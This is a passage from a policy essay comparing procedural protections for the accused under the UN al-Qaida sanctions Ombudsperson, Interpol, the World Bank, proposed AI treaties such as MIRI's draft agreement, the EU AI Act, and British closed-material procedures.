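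The recommendations are confidential, however, so an outsider cannot check each one against its outcome. The absence of overrides also has more than one possible explanation. Under reverse consensus, a government that opposes removal needs the support of all the other members, including any that distrust the original accusation. If it took the matter to the full Council, it would have to defend a listing that an independent reviewer had found unsupported. Members may therefore accept recommendations they dislike because resisting is too much trouble, which is a good result for the petitioner.

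Governments may also try to influence the recommendation before the Ombudsperson makes it. Malanjum wrote that states should not "attempt to influence or coax" him towards a particular outcome, and that he could not tell any government the direction of his reasoning before he submitted a report. His warning does not prove that any government succeeded, but there would also be no overrides if an Ombudsperson had quietly avoided recommendations likely to be overridden.

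### The record, and why 70 per cent is not an error rate

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 requests, and 105 of them had gone through the full procedure. The Committee granted 72 and refused 33, according to *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum, 2025). As a result of the successful requests, it removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list, plus one organisation that turned out to be another name for an entity already listed. In four other cases the Committee removed the person before the procedure had finished, and one petitioner withdrew. Six months earlier, the Committee had granted 71 requests and refused 31.

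The success rate is therefore just under 69 per cent, but this does not show that more than two thirds of the list was wrong. The office sees only people who apply, and they are not a random sample of a list that still has more than 300 names. A committed member of Al-Qaida has no reason to apply, and a fighter in hiding is less likely to do so than someone with a good answer to the allegations, money for a lawyer and a settled address. The petitioner had a lawyer in 64 of the 112 cases.

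The selection also works in the other direction, because some people with good cases never apply. Malanjum believed that many listed people did not know the office existed, especially in South-East Asia, and spent part of his term giving talks in the region. He received no new requests between late March and late September 2024 and accepted only one in the next six months. Listed people who have died do not apply either, and their names can stay on the list for years. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) includes Hassan Ghul, an Al-Qaida courier whom a drone strike reportedly killed in October 2012 and whose name the Committee removed in May 2026.

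The Ombudsperson's test also makes outcomes hard to interpret. A successful request shows that the listing lacked a sufficient basis at the time of review, often ten or twenty years after the Committee added the name. It shows little about whether the listing was justified when it was made. A refusal shows that the listing has a reasonable basis, but not that the accusation is true.

The rate has also fallen over time. Prost's second successor, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati (2018), reported that the Committee had granted 57 of 74 requests, or 77 per cent, by August 2018. Of the 31 requests decided between then and March 2025, it granted 15, slightly less than half. If the 70 per cent measured errors in the list, the list would have had to become much more accurate in a few years. It is more likely that the people with the strongest cases applied first, and that later applicants included more who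 had already failed once.

A better estimate would need to count the cases in which the Ombudsperson found no link at any time. The comprehensive reports contain that information, but the UN keeps them confidential. In September 2024 a state outside the Committee proposed publishing the reports on people who had won their cases. Malanjum was sympathetic and suggested publishing redacted versions, but worried that governments would share less information if they expected it to become public.

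### The Ombudsperson's independence

The Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson in close consultation with the Committee, so the states whose listings are under review have a say in choosing the reviewer. The Ombudsperson may not seek or receive instructions from any government. That rule protects against direct orders, but the Ombudsperson has none of the job security that lets judges in most countries rule against the government that pays them.

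The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract. In his March 2025 report, Malanjum described his position as increasingly uncertain because the contract depended on approval of the UN budget and the Secretariat could no longer guarantee funding for longer periods. UN rules also limit total service. Guterres (2024), in *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, reappointed Malanjum until 13 February 2027, the longest the rules permitted and four months before the office's mandate was due to expire. The Council must renew that mandate every few years or the office closes.

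Two earlier departures had already shown the weakness of the arrangement. Catherine Marchi-Uhel, a French judge who succeeded Prost, left in August 2017, and the post was vacant for about eleven months. Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge, took over in July 2018 and repeatedly complained that the office lacked institutional independence. He left in December 2021 with the complaint unresolved. European Sanctions' *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed* (2022) reports that the Secretary-General appointed Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, in January 2022.

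Malanjum reached the same conclusion as his predecessor. In 2024 he acknowledged that the Secretariat increasingly let him manage his own staff, but wrote that its measures did not "truly resolve the underlying structural problems". He was also concerned about what happens to the staff when there is no Ombudsperson to protect them, since the office has no deputy.

Lack of money is a more ordinary threat to independence, and it probably does more harm. During the UN's cash shortage, the Secretariat told Malanjum that it could not pay for a trip to interview one petitioner. He cancelled meetings with the petitioner, a character witness and the authorities in the country's capital, missed his deadline, and had to ask the Committee for two extra months. The Committee agreed, and the trip took place once the money came through. Malanjum did not think the delay had made the procedure unfair, but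 he warned against treating it as a precedent. Slow translation also delayed new requests and finished reports. These problems may not have been intended to influence any case, and the Committee helped to fix them, but a court with its own budget would not have had to ask the accusing side for more time.

On 4 March 2025, nearly two years before his term was due to end, Malanjum submitted his resignation with effect from 1 October. He did not link it to the budget problems he described in that month's report, and said he was giving early notice so that the Secretariat could find a successor without a gap. He also told the person whose request he had just accepted that someone else would have to finish the case. The office continued to operate after he left. The United Nations' *September/August 2026* (2026) lists a report from it covering 16 December 2025 to 14 July 2026.

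These are faults of administration, as supporters of the inside reviewer can point out, and a longer contract and a separate budget would cure them at little cost and without amending the UN Charter. But three Ombudspersons in a row left before an orderly handover was in place. The Council could have fixed the contract any time it renewed the office's mandate, and has so far only asked the Secretariat to do better.

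### The deadlock over committee chairs

The Committee can also fail to function, and in 2025 and 2026 it went months without a chair. One of the Security Council's ten elected members normally chairs each of its committees. The Council's members negotiate these posts every year as a package, which the five permanent members must approve, so a dispute over one committee delays them all. In 2025 the Council did not agree until 29 May.

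The main dispute in 2026 was about Iran. In autumn 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom restored UN sanctions that the Council had suspended under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Russia and China regard the move as invalid and refuse to recognise the committee that oversees those sanctions, while the three Western permanent members insisted that it have a chair like any other committee. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Colombia proposed appointing the Iran chair separately, which the Western states accepted, but Russia and China objected because the plan required the Iran committee to meet. On 19 August, the ten elected members and the five states due to join the Council in 2027 called the deadlock the longest such delay in the Council's history, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month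 deadlock* (2026).

The state holding the Council's monthly presidency stood in for the missing chairs. According to Security Council Report, the presidents did the bare minimum of work, partly because they had no time for more and partly because some members thought that normal service would reduce the pressure to settle. The presidents' politics also affected the work. In May 2026 China chose not to circulate a report on the Iran committee because it did not accept that the committee existed, and Colombia circulated it after taking over in June.

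None of this involved people accused of links to Al-Qaida, but their cases pass through the same system. The 1267 Committee still did some work. It decided Ombudsperson cases in February and March 2025, when it had no chair, and removed seven names in May 2026, including several of people reported dead. Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026) records three more removals on 24 October.

Reverse consensus helps here, because a deadlocked committee cannot agree to keep a name on the list. But the 60 days start only when the Committee has finished considering the report, which requires someone to call a meeting. The resolution sets time limits for this too, though no one outside the Council can enforce them. When Malanjum signed his report on 28 March 2025, one of his cases had been waiting for the Committee since 31 January. The deadlock also delayed improvements to the procedure. Malanjum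 had planned to continue discussing the publication of his reports with the Committee's next chair, but there was no new chair.

### Lists without an Ombudsperson

The Security Council runs more than a dozen sanctions regimes, covering places such as Libya, Haiti, Yemen and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but only the list for ISIL and Al-Qaida has an Ombudsperson. When the Council introduced reverse consensus in June 2011, it also moved the Taliban to a separate list, and the people on it lost access to the Ombudsperson. Everyone on the other lists still has to use the focal point. The 2003 resolution on Iraq targeted the Swiss accounts of Khalaf Al-Dulimi, who also had no recourse beyond the focal point.

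The Council strengthened the focal point in July 2024, allowing it to gather information and speak with petitioners. But the focal point cannot recommend an outcome, and removal still depends on consensus in the relevant committee. The justification for treating the other regimes differently is that they are meant to influence particular conflicts, so a listing may be part of a negotiation with a government or an armed group. For example, the Council may list a general to make him sign a ceasefire. That explains why the Council might want to decide such cases politically, but not why someone it mistook for the general should have no independent reviewer.

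The history also weakens the argument that an institution will extend fair procedures once it is used to them. Fifteen years of Ombudsperson cases have produced no known disaster, yet the Council has not extended the office's mandate to a second sanctions list. The office covers only the al-Qaida regime, the one that European courts had repeatedly attacked.

Ben Emmerson, the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, concluded in 2012 that the system still fell short of the minimum standards of due process. According to the Charity & Security Network, he proposed a "sunset clause" under which every listing would lapse after a set time unless the Committee renewed it. He also wanted the Council to accept the Ombudsperson's decisions as final. The Council has adopted neither proposal, although it now reviews names at regular intervals. Periodic review differs from a time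 limit, under which a state that wants to keep a name must get the other fourteen members to agree.

### Internal reviewers whose decisions bind: Interpol and the World Bank

Other international bodies have given their internal reviewers the final decision. Interpol, the police cooperation organisation, circulates "red notices", in which one country asks the police of all the others to find and provisionally arrest a wanted person. Some governments have used them against dissidents, although Interpol's constitution forbids it from taking part in political matters. A person who objects can apply to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, a body of outside specialists elected by Interpol's General Assembly. Since March 2017 the Commission's decisions have been final and binding on Interpol. Once it finds a request to correct or delete a record admissible, it has nine months to decide,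 and Interpol's secretariat then has one month to comply.

The Commission is in a stronger position than the Ombudsperson, but it controls only Interpol's files, and the country that asked for the arrest keeps its own warrant. Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a refugee footballer from Bahrain, at Bangkok airport in November 2018 because of a red notice. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, since its rules protect refugees from requests by the country they fled, but he spent more than two months in a Thai prison while Bahrain pursued his extradition.

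The World Bank's procedure is closer to a trial. When its investigators believe that a company has committed fraud or corruption in a project that the Bank finances, they submit the evidence to the Bank's Suspension and Debarment Officer. If the officer finds the evidence sufficient, the officer sends it to the company with a proposed penalty, usually a period of exclusion from Bank contracts, and the Bank can suspend the company in the meantime. If the company does not contest the case, the penalty takes effect. Otherwise, the case goes to the Sanctions Board, whose seven members are not on the Bank's staff. The Board considers the case afresh, can hold a hearing, and decides whether misconduct is more likely than not. Neither side can appeal its decision.

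The Board also publishes its decisions in full, so companies and lawyers can see how it has treated similar evidence and whether it has been consistent. Nobody can do that with the Ombudsperson's reports. The Board's decisions also have effects beyond the Bank, because under a 2010 agreement several regional development banks exclude any company that the World Bank bars for more than a year.

Both institutions have an easier task than the Security Council. Interpol only has to delete an entry from its own database, and the World Bank only has to decide whom to pay. A company that bids for the Bank's money has agreed to its rules, whereas nobody on the 1267 list agreed to the Council's. The evidence in a procurement case is mostly invoices, bids and emails, which the Bank can show to the company while revealing few secrets.

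Council members have sometimes suggested that the Council cannot let a reviewer make the final decision because the Charter makes the Council responsible for peace and security. Earlier UN practice casts doubt on that. In 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly had to pay compensation awarded by the UN's staff tribunal, although the Assembly had created the tribunal and could abolish it. In 1993 the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII, established the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the Council had no power to reverse the tribunal's acquittals.

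## What AI treaty proposals offer the accused

The MIRI draft agreement, one of the most detailed AI treaty texts available, leaves the final decision in a disputed case to the governments most likely to make the accusation. A treaty could instead let outside reviewers decide, as Interpol and the World Bank do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They call it an example, leave many details to annexes that governments would negotiate, and accept that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

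Under the draft, member states would ban the largest training runs, move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that could make AI much more capable. Suppose Brazil has joined, and the United States suspects a company in São Paulo of running a covert AI project. The company denies it.

### When a breach counts as building superintelligence

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²³ FLOP that modifies an existing model. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either can refuse, and the draft does not require them to give reasons.

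These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computation at which the ban begins. The rules on registration and monitoring apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university lab, so the accused could be a university department.

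Under Article II, AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and Article XII allows force only against activities with that aim. The United States would therefore need credible evidence that the São Paulo company had exceeded a limit without permission, but no evidence of what the company wanted to build. The treaty's technical staff could exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But a company that trained a very large weather model without applying for an exemption would be in the same legal position as one trying to build superintelligence. The draft contains no procedure for rebutting this presumption.

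The head of the technical staff can also change a threshold with immediate effect if he or she considers delay a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approves it for longer. The draft has no grace period for a run that was lawful when it began.

### The Executive Council and its voting rule

Article III creates that governing body, the Executive Council. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can admit others. It sets policy, approves inspections and oversees the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips and check how their owners use them. All "proactive" decisions of the Council require consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term and can recall them, but the draft lists no grounds for recall.

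Article X also commits each of the two founding members to an independent verification effort that builds on its intelligence services, and the technical body must pass them everything it learns, unfiltered. The draft does not give the accused government the same access. The accuser could be one of only two members of this Council, whereas the state that proposed a name to the 1267 Committee was usually one of fifteen.

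MIRI describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" of disputes. That description may be fair for a complaint by Brazil against Argentina, but not for a US accusation against the company in São Paulo, because the United States would be both the accuser and half of the Council.

### Inspections and remote shutdown

Article X also allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. Any member state can request one if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities, and the Council must approve it by consensus. Brazil would then have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from other member states could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

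Under the draft, both the requesting government and the inspected one must approve the inspectors, who may tell the Council only what is relevant to the treaty. A country can receive at most twenty challenge inspections a year, though the Council can change that number.

An inspection is probably an innocent company's best chance to clear its name. Brazil could request one itself, but the consensus rule would let the United States block it. The rule also lets the United States and China each veto inspections on their own territory. The draft borrows the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No single government can therefore block an inspection of itself or an ally. If the requesting state has abused the procedure, the council must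 consider whether that state should bear the cost.

Shutdown requires even less evidence than an inspection. Under Article VII, monitoring of registered data centres may include technology that lets the Executive Council deactivate chips remotely "if compliance cannot be verified". If the technical body concludes that its methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. Neither clause requires any sign of wrongdoing. A company could lose the use of its data centre because the monitoring methods were inadequate, with no right to a hearing and no deadline for a review.

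Remote deactivation would at least need the agreement of both founding members, if it counts as a proactive decision. Current chips are not secure enough for it, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a capable state. They mention letting the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters as a deterrent to withdrawal, but they left this more drastic option out of the draft. If the Council switched off chips in São Paulo directly, the company would have no national measure to challenge in court.

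### Five days to explain

Under Article XI, a member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty notifies that government, the Director-General and the Council. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. Scher and colleagues shortened the second deadline from the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

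If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council supplies "appropriate information", and it may ask the technical body to collect more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that member states take Protective Actions.

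This gives Brazil notice and a chance to reply, but not the evidence, because the accuser has to share only its "concern". Brazil also cannot ask the Council to rule on the American accusation. It could only lodge a complaint of its own. Article XI expressly allows, for example, a complaint that the United States was misusing its powers.

The consensus rule helps the accused at this stage, because China could block a finding against the São Paulo company by withholding its agreement. But this protection depends on China's relations with Brazil and the United States at the time, and a company in a country that neither China nor the United States cared about could not count on it.

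The Chemical Weapons Convention also encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice where appropriate. Scher and colleagues mention this in their commentary, but Article XI of their draft has no such provision.

### Protective Actions

Under Article XII, a single member state may sabotage a project by cyber operation, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force without any ruling from the Council. The state needs "credible evidence" that somebody is carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or imminently intends to. The action must be necessary and proportionate. It should also be a last resort, after sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations".

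The article also forbids the acting state from using the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. The state must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the equipment, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed.

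Article XII lists the steps that come before force, and asking the accused for an explanation is not among them. The United States could therefore attack the São Paulo data centre without first giving Brazil its 36 hours and five days. Article I commits member states to the dispute procedure to avoid unnecessary Protective Actions, and Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but no clause requires them to wait.

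The draft does not define credible evidence. The phrase resembles the UN Ombudsperson's test, a "reasonable and credible basis", but the Ombudsperson applies that test to material from both sides and has no stake in the outcome. Under Article XII, the state that wants to act decides whether its own intelligence is credible enough and whether the situation is too urgent for sanctions. Anyone who shares the draft's premise that superintelligence could arrive quickly and kill everyone will probably regard most cases as urgent.

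The acting state must publish a Protective Action Statement when it begins or "as soon as security permits". The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the activities and equipment targeted, and commit the state to stopping once the target meets stated conditions. This protects the target, because the owner of a sabotaged data centre would learn who had done it and why. Those behind Stuxnet did not tell the operators of Iran's centrifuges either of these things. But the statement does not have to contain evidence, and a government that wanted secrecy could claim for years that security did not yet permit publication.

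### Review by a Council that includes the acting state

After a Protective Action, the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If the Council finds that it was not, the Council can take the same measures it can take against any other violation. No one else reviews the action.

Suppose the United States has disabled the São Paulo data centre, and the company had only been running old models for paying customers. China believes the attack was unjustified, and the United States disagrees. Since Council decisions require consensus, the Council makes no finding. One could argue that a review is not a "proactive" decision and so falls outside the consensus rule, but the draft contains no other voting rule. The result would be the same if China had attacked a company in Vietnam and the United States objected. If the two had acted together,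 neither would have reason to complain.

The review could go against a state outside the Council. If the United Kingdom carried out the attack on its own initiative, the United States and China could jointly find it disproportionate, but either could veto the finding to protect an ally. Enlarging the Council would weaken the review further, because each new member could veto findings against itself and its allies. The only review in the draft therefore cannot restrain the two states most able to carry out such attacks unless they agree to findings against themselves.

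The UN Charter has a limited rule requiring members to stand aside from their own cases, but the draft has none. Adding one would not be enough, because the Council has only two members. China alone would judge American attacks and the United States alone would judge Chinese ones, and neither government would accept that. With or without such a rule, a Council of two rivals cannot review its own members fairly, so a useful review would need somebody from outside it.

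A deadlock would also leave everyone's legal position unclear. Under Article XII, member states agree not to retaliate against Protective Actions that meet its requirements. If the Council made no finding, the United States would say that its action met the requirements, and Brazil would disagree and impose sanctions. The governments would then be arguing much as they would without a treaty.

Even a finding against the United States would do little for the company. The Council's measures, such as closer monitoring and the surrender of AI hardware, suit a state that has broken the limits on AI. They might deter another mistaken attack, but the company would not get its data centre back.

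### The reasons for this design

Scher and colleagues give reasons for most of these choices, mainly their fear that AI could advance too fast for slow procedures. They kept the Council small so that the rules could adapt quickly, and built it around the United States and China because no agreement would work without them. Both countries might refuse to join a treaty under which other governments could outvote them. The founders of the UN gave five states a veto in 1945 for a similar reason.

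They also point out that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" that it considers necessary for its own security. They argue that writing this power into the treaty makes deterrence clearer and allows the treaty to limit it. A suspect is better off under this draft than under deterrence without a treaty, which has no conditions, public statement or review.

The point about self-defence is correct as a prediction about powerful states, but it applies equally to the rules on necessity, proportionality and last resort. A state could ignore those too, and Scher and colleagues still included them. They evidently think written limits have some value even when nobody can enforce them. An independent finding that a state had broken those limits would have value for the same reason, since allies and domestic critics could cite it. The need for speed is no objection to a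 finding made after the action.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers for authoritarian purposes. They suggest narrow powers, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards, and argue that a few people controlling superintelligence would be far more dangerous. They also expect that states could usually shut down data centres without much collateral damage. That may be true of physical harm, but some data centres run commercial services, and the draft protects their customers only through the general duty to limit harm.

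### Those who cannot complain

Only member states can start the dispute procedure. The company in São Paulo would have to persuade the Brazilian government to act for it, much as people on the early 1267 list depended on their governments. If Brazil preferred good relations with Washington, the company would have no one to present its case.

The one right private researchers have, under Article VIII, is to ask the technical body whether a line of research is restricted and to request changes to the definitions. This helps honest researchers stay within the rules, but it doesn't help those already accused. National law governs the penalties for individuals, which must be proportionate to the offence, so a researcher on trial would have whatever rights the national courts allow. American and Chinese officials may also interview researchers with relevant experience, and the researchers' own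 government may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct.

The draft gives whistleblowers much more protection than it gives the accused. Member states must protect them and their families from dismissal, prosecution and violence, offer them asylum, and keep their identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. Mistreating a whistleblower violates the treaty. Someone who reports the São Paulo company in good faith would therefore have more rights under the draft than the company. The treaty depends on informants, and those who risk prison need protection, but these clauses also show that a treaty between states can give rights to individuals.

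The draft provides no compensation for mistaken action. Its commentary mentions compensating people who give up their chips, for instance where the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Governments might also buy privately owned chips, or pay a reduced price for broken ones, to encourage owners to hand them over. The commentary also suggests financial incentives for whistleblowers.

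States outside the treaty are worse off than Brazil because they can be the target of a Protective Action but cannot use the dispute procedure. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it, so such a state could still rely on the UN Charter's rules on force. A government that withdraws from the treaty must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be the target of Protective Actions afterwards.

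### Review in other AI proposals

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes easier exit terms for an agreement among China and the NATO countries. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. A state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke assumes that violations might lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, but includes no procedure for a state or company to contest an accusation.

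The right to leave protects a state that considers itself wrongly accused, although other states may take its departure as proof of guilt. It does not help a company whose government stays in the treaty. Finke's survey of earlier treaties includes several disputes over alleged violations. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating the ban on biological weapons, and Russia has accused the United States of the same. Russia also suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, after alleging American breaches. Finke warns that a treaty which takes away too much sovereignty makes violations more likely. A state that cannot contest a false charge may well feel that it has given up too much sovereignty.

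*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or projects, against agreed standards. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The accused would therefore be a government that failed to regulate its companies, and a careful company could lose its export markets because its regulators were weak. The abstract sets out these penalties but mentions no appeal against a refusal of certification.

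The certification proposal uses the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, as one of its models. A country can comment on a draft evaluation before the task force adopts it, but no court hears appeals against the task force's lists of countries with weak controls. A certification scheme could easily copy the comment stage, which would help most if companies could comment too.

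*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules enforced partly through hardware. Chips could have built-in limits on computation, or shut down automatically when a cluster exceeded a threshold. Regulators would seize illicit chips and fine data centres that broke the rules. The proposal has components for rule-making, enforcement and verification, but no separate component for appeals. The paper compares the system to taxation, in which employers withhold tax in advance and auditors check afterwards. Most countries also let taxpayers contest the bill before a tribunal. Such a right would matter more with chips that shut down automatically, because no official would have considered the owner's circumstances beforehand.

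Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on detecting secret violations and excludes enforcement, so it does not discuss review. Finke observes that researchers have naturally worked on the restrictions before considering how an agreement should end. Appeals have probably been neglected for the same reason.

### Procedural rights under the EU AI Act

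The European Union already combines strong powers over AI companies with a right of appeal. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules against providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it.

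The Commission usually begins by asking for documents. Its request must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Before demanding changes, it may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

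Article 94 of the Act gives providers the procedural rights in an EU product-safety regulation of 2019. The authority must state the exact grounds for a decision, communicate it without delay and explain the available remedies. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Court of Justice required a similar sequence for asset freezes in *Kadi*.

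Before it imposes a fine, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives people a general right to see their files, subject to confidentiality and business secrets.

The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of computation has the high-impact capabilities that trigger stricter duties. When the provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article II of the MIRI draft agreement offers no comparable opportunity.

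If the provider still objects, it can sue in the General Court within two months, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Non-EU companies can sue on the same terms as EU companies. Suing does not automatically suspend the decision, but the judges can order a suspension. The courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them.

The Commission investigates, accuses and decides, so until a case reaches court the provider is in no better a position than Brazil before the Executive Council. But judges whom the Commission cannot overrule or dismiss make the final decision.

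These rights are easier to grant under the Act than they would be under an AI treaty. The evidence comes largely from the provider's own documents and model, not from spies. A court can order a fine repaid with interest and let a model back onto the market. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, and research and development before a model goes on the market, so it would mostly not cover a covert project that never sold anything.

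The EU could also rely on courts that its member states had accepted decades earlier. The United States and China have no such court in common, and neither accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In a treaty, the two governments would have to create a tribunal or agree to use an existing one.

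## Whether secret evidence can be tested fairly

A body looking for covert AI projects would often depend on an informer, an intercepted message or a satellite image, unlike the Commission under the EU AI Act. A government that discloses such evidence may lose its source. Suppose the accusation is that a company's engineers discussed a hidden training run at a meeting on 4 March. If only three people attended, the company can work out who talked. But leaving out the date and the meeting would make the accusation too vague for an innocent company to rebut.

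The simplest compromise is a summary, like the one the 1267 Committee wrote on Mr Kadi. Since 2013 the Court of Justice has required such summaries to be specific, but the accuser still writes them and decides what to leave out, so the accused can't tell whether the withheld evidence includes anything in their favour.

### Special advocates in Britain

Britain tries to test secret evidence fairly by letting a lawyer for the accused see the whole file. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for detaining Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, without letting a proper court examine the security case against him. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating a special tribunal for immigration cases that involve national security. Blackbourn's *Closed Material Procedures in the Radicalisation Cases* traces how secret hearings spread from this tribunal to counter-terrorism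 cases and then, under the Justice and Security Act 2013, to civil proceedings in general.

In the High Court's *Al Libi v Home Office* (2026), Mr Justice Chamberlain explained that the court can base its decision on "closed" material, which it withholds from a party because disclosure would harm national security or another important public interest. Special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers appointed by the government's Law Officers, act in that party's interests during the secret part of the case.

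A special advocate can argue that material is not secret and should go to the accused, and can challenge whatever stays closed. But after reading the closed file, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with the accused without permission. An advocate who reads that the accused met a bomb-maker in Leeds on a certain day would normally need permission to ask where the accused was that day.

Advocates have nevertheless caught mistakes. In 2006 an advocate who happened to be acting in two cases noticed that the government had given contradictory secret accounts of the same false passport. The two accused men could not have discovered this because neither had seen the evidence.

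A 2026 dispute concerned the same kind of cross-checking. Rachel Toney was the special advocate for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a Guantanamo detainee who is suing the British government. On 20 January, government officials opened the safe in her chambers while she was away, took her case notes and deleted files from her laptop, according to Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office*. Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* says the material included privileged documents from a separate case, which she had used successfully in secret hearings for Mr al-Libi.

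Chamberlain condemned the seizure in June. He also held that the ordinary rules on disclosed documents apply to special advocates. Those rules generally bar a lawyer from using documents outside the case in which the other side disclosed them, unless a court or the other side agrees. An advocate who notices a contradiction between secret files from two cases may therefore need permission to use it.

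The system also depends on the government for staff and facilities. The UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure*, by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, recommended better support. In UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), special advocates complained that the government had not discussed the recommendations with them, and that support was especially poor in Northern Ireland. Ouseley had also criticised how long the government took to publish its annual figures on secret hearings. The UK government's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026), which covers the year to June 2025, came out a year later.

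### How much the accused must know

The main European rule comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). After the attacks of September 2001, Britain detained foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. They could appeal to a special tribunal, where special advocates dealt with the closed evidence.

The court accepted that a special advocate can partly make up for secrecy, but only if the detainee knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate "effective instructions". The government may withhold most of the evidence if the allegations it discloses are specific. The court's example was an allegation that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. The detainee could offer an alibi, or an innocent reason for being there, without knowing who had reported it. But if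 the disclosed allegations are only general assertions and the tribunal relies mainly on secret material, the procedure is unfair.

The court applied this test to each detainee separately. It found that Britain had given five of them enough detail but had treated four unfairly. Two of the four were accused of raising money for terrorists. One had seen evidence that large sums passed through his bank account, and the other had seen evidence of fraud, but the government withheld the evidence said to connect the money to terrorism. They could explain the money but could not challenge that connection, on which the accusation depended.

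Four months later Britain's highest court had to apply the rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects without a trial. All nine judges followed Strasbourg, as UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others* recounts. Lord Hoffmann did so reluctantly. He thought the Strasbourg decision was wrong and might destroy the system of control orders, because sometimes the government can't disclose even the essence of an allegation without exposing its source. It would then have to expose the source or give up the order.

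The decision led the government to revoke the orders against two of the men, according to *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, a later ruling on damages. One of them, known as AE, had received his order, which included an 18-hour curfew, in May 2006. The public could not tell whether the government had released dangerous people or dropped weak cases.

Hoffmann's objection is stronger when the danger is greater. Some judges have also doubted whether disclosure is worthwhile when the secret evidence is overwhelming. But evidence often looks overwhelming until someone explains it, and a judge who has heard only one side can't know which explanations are missing.

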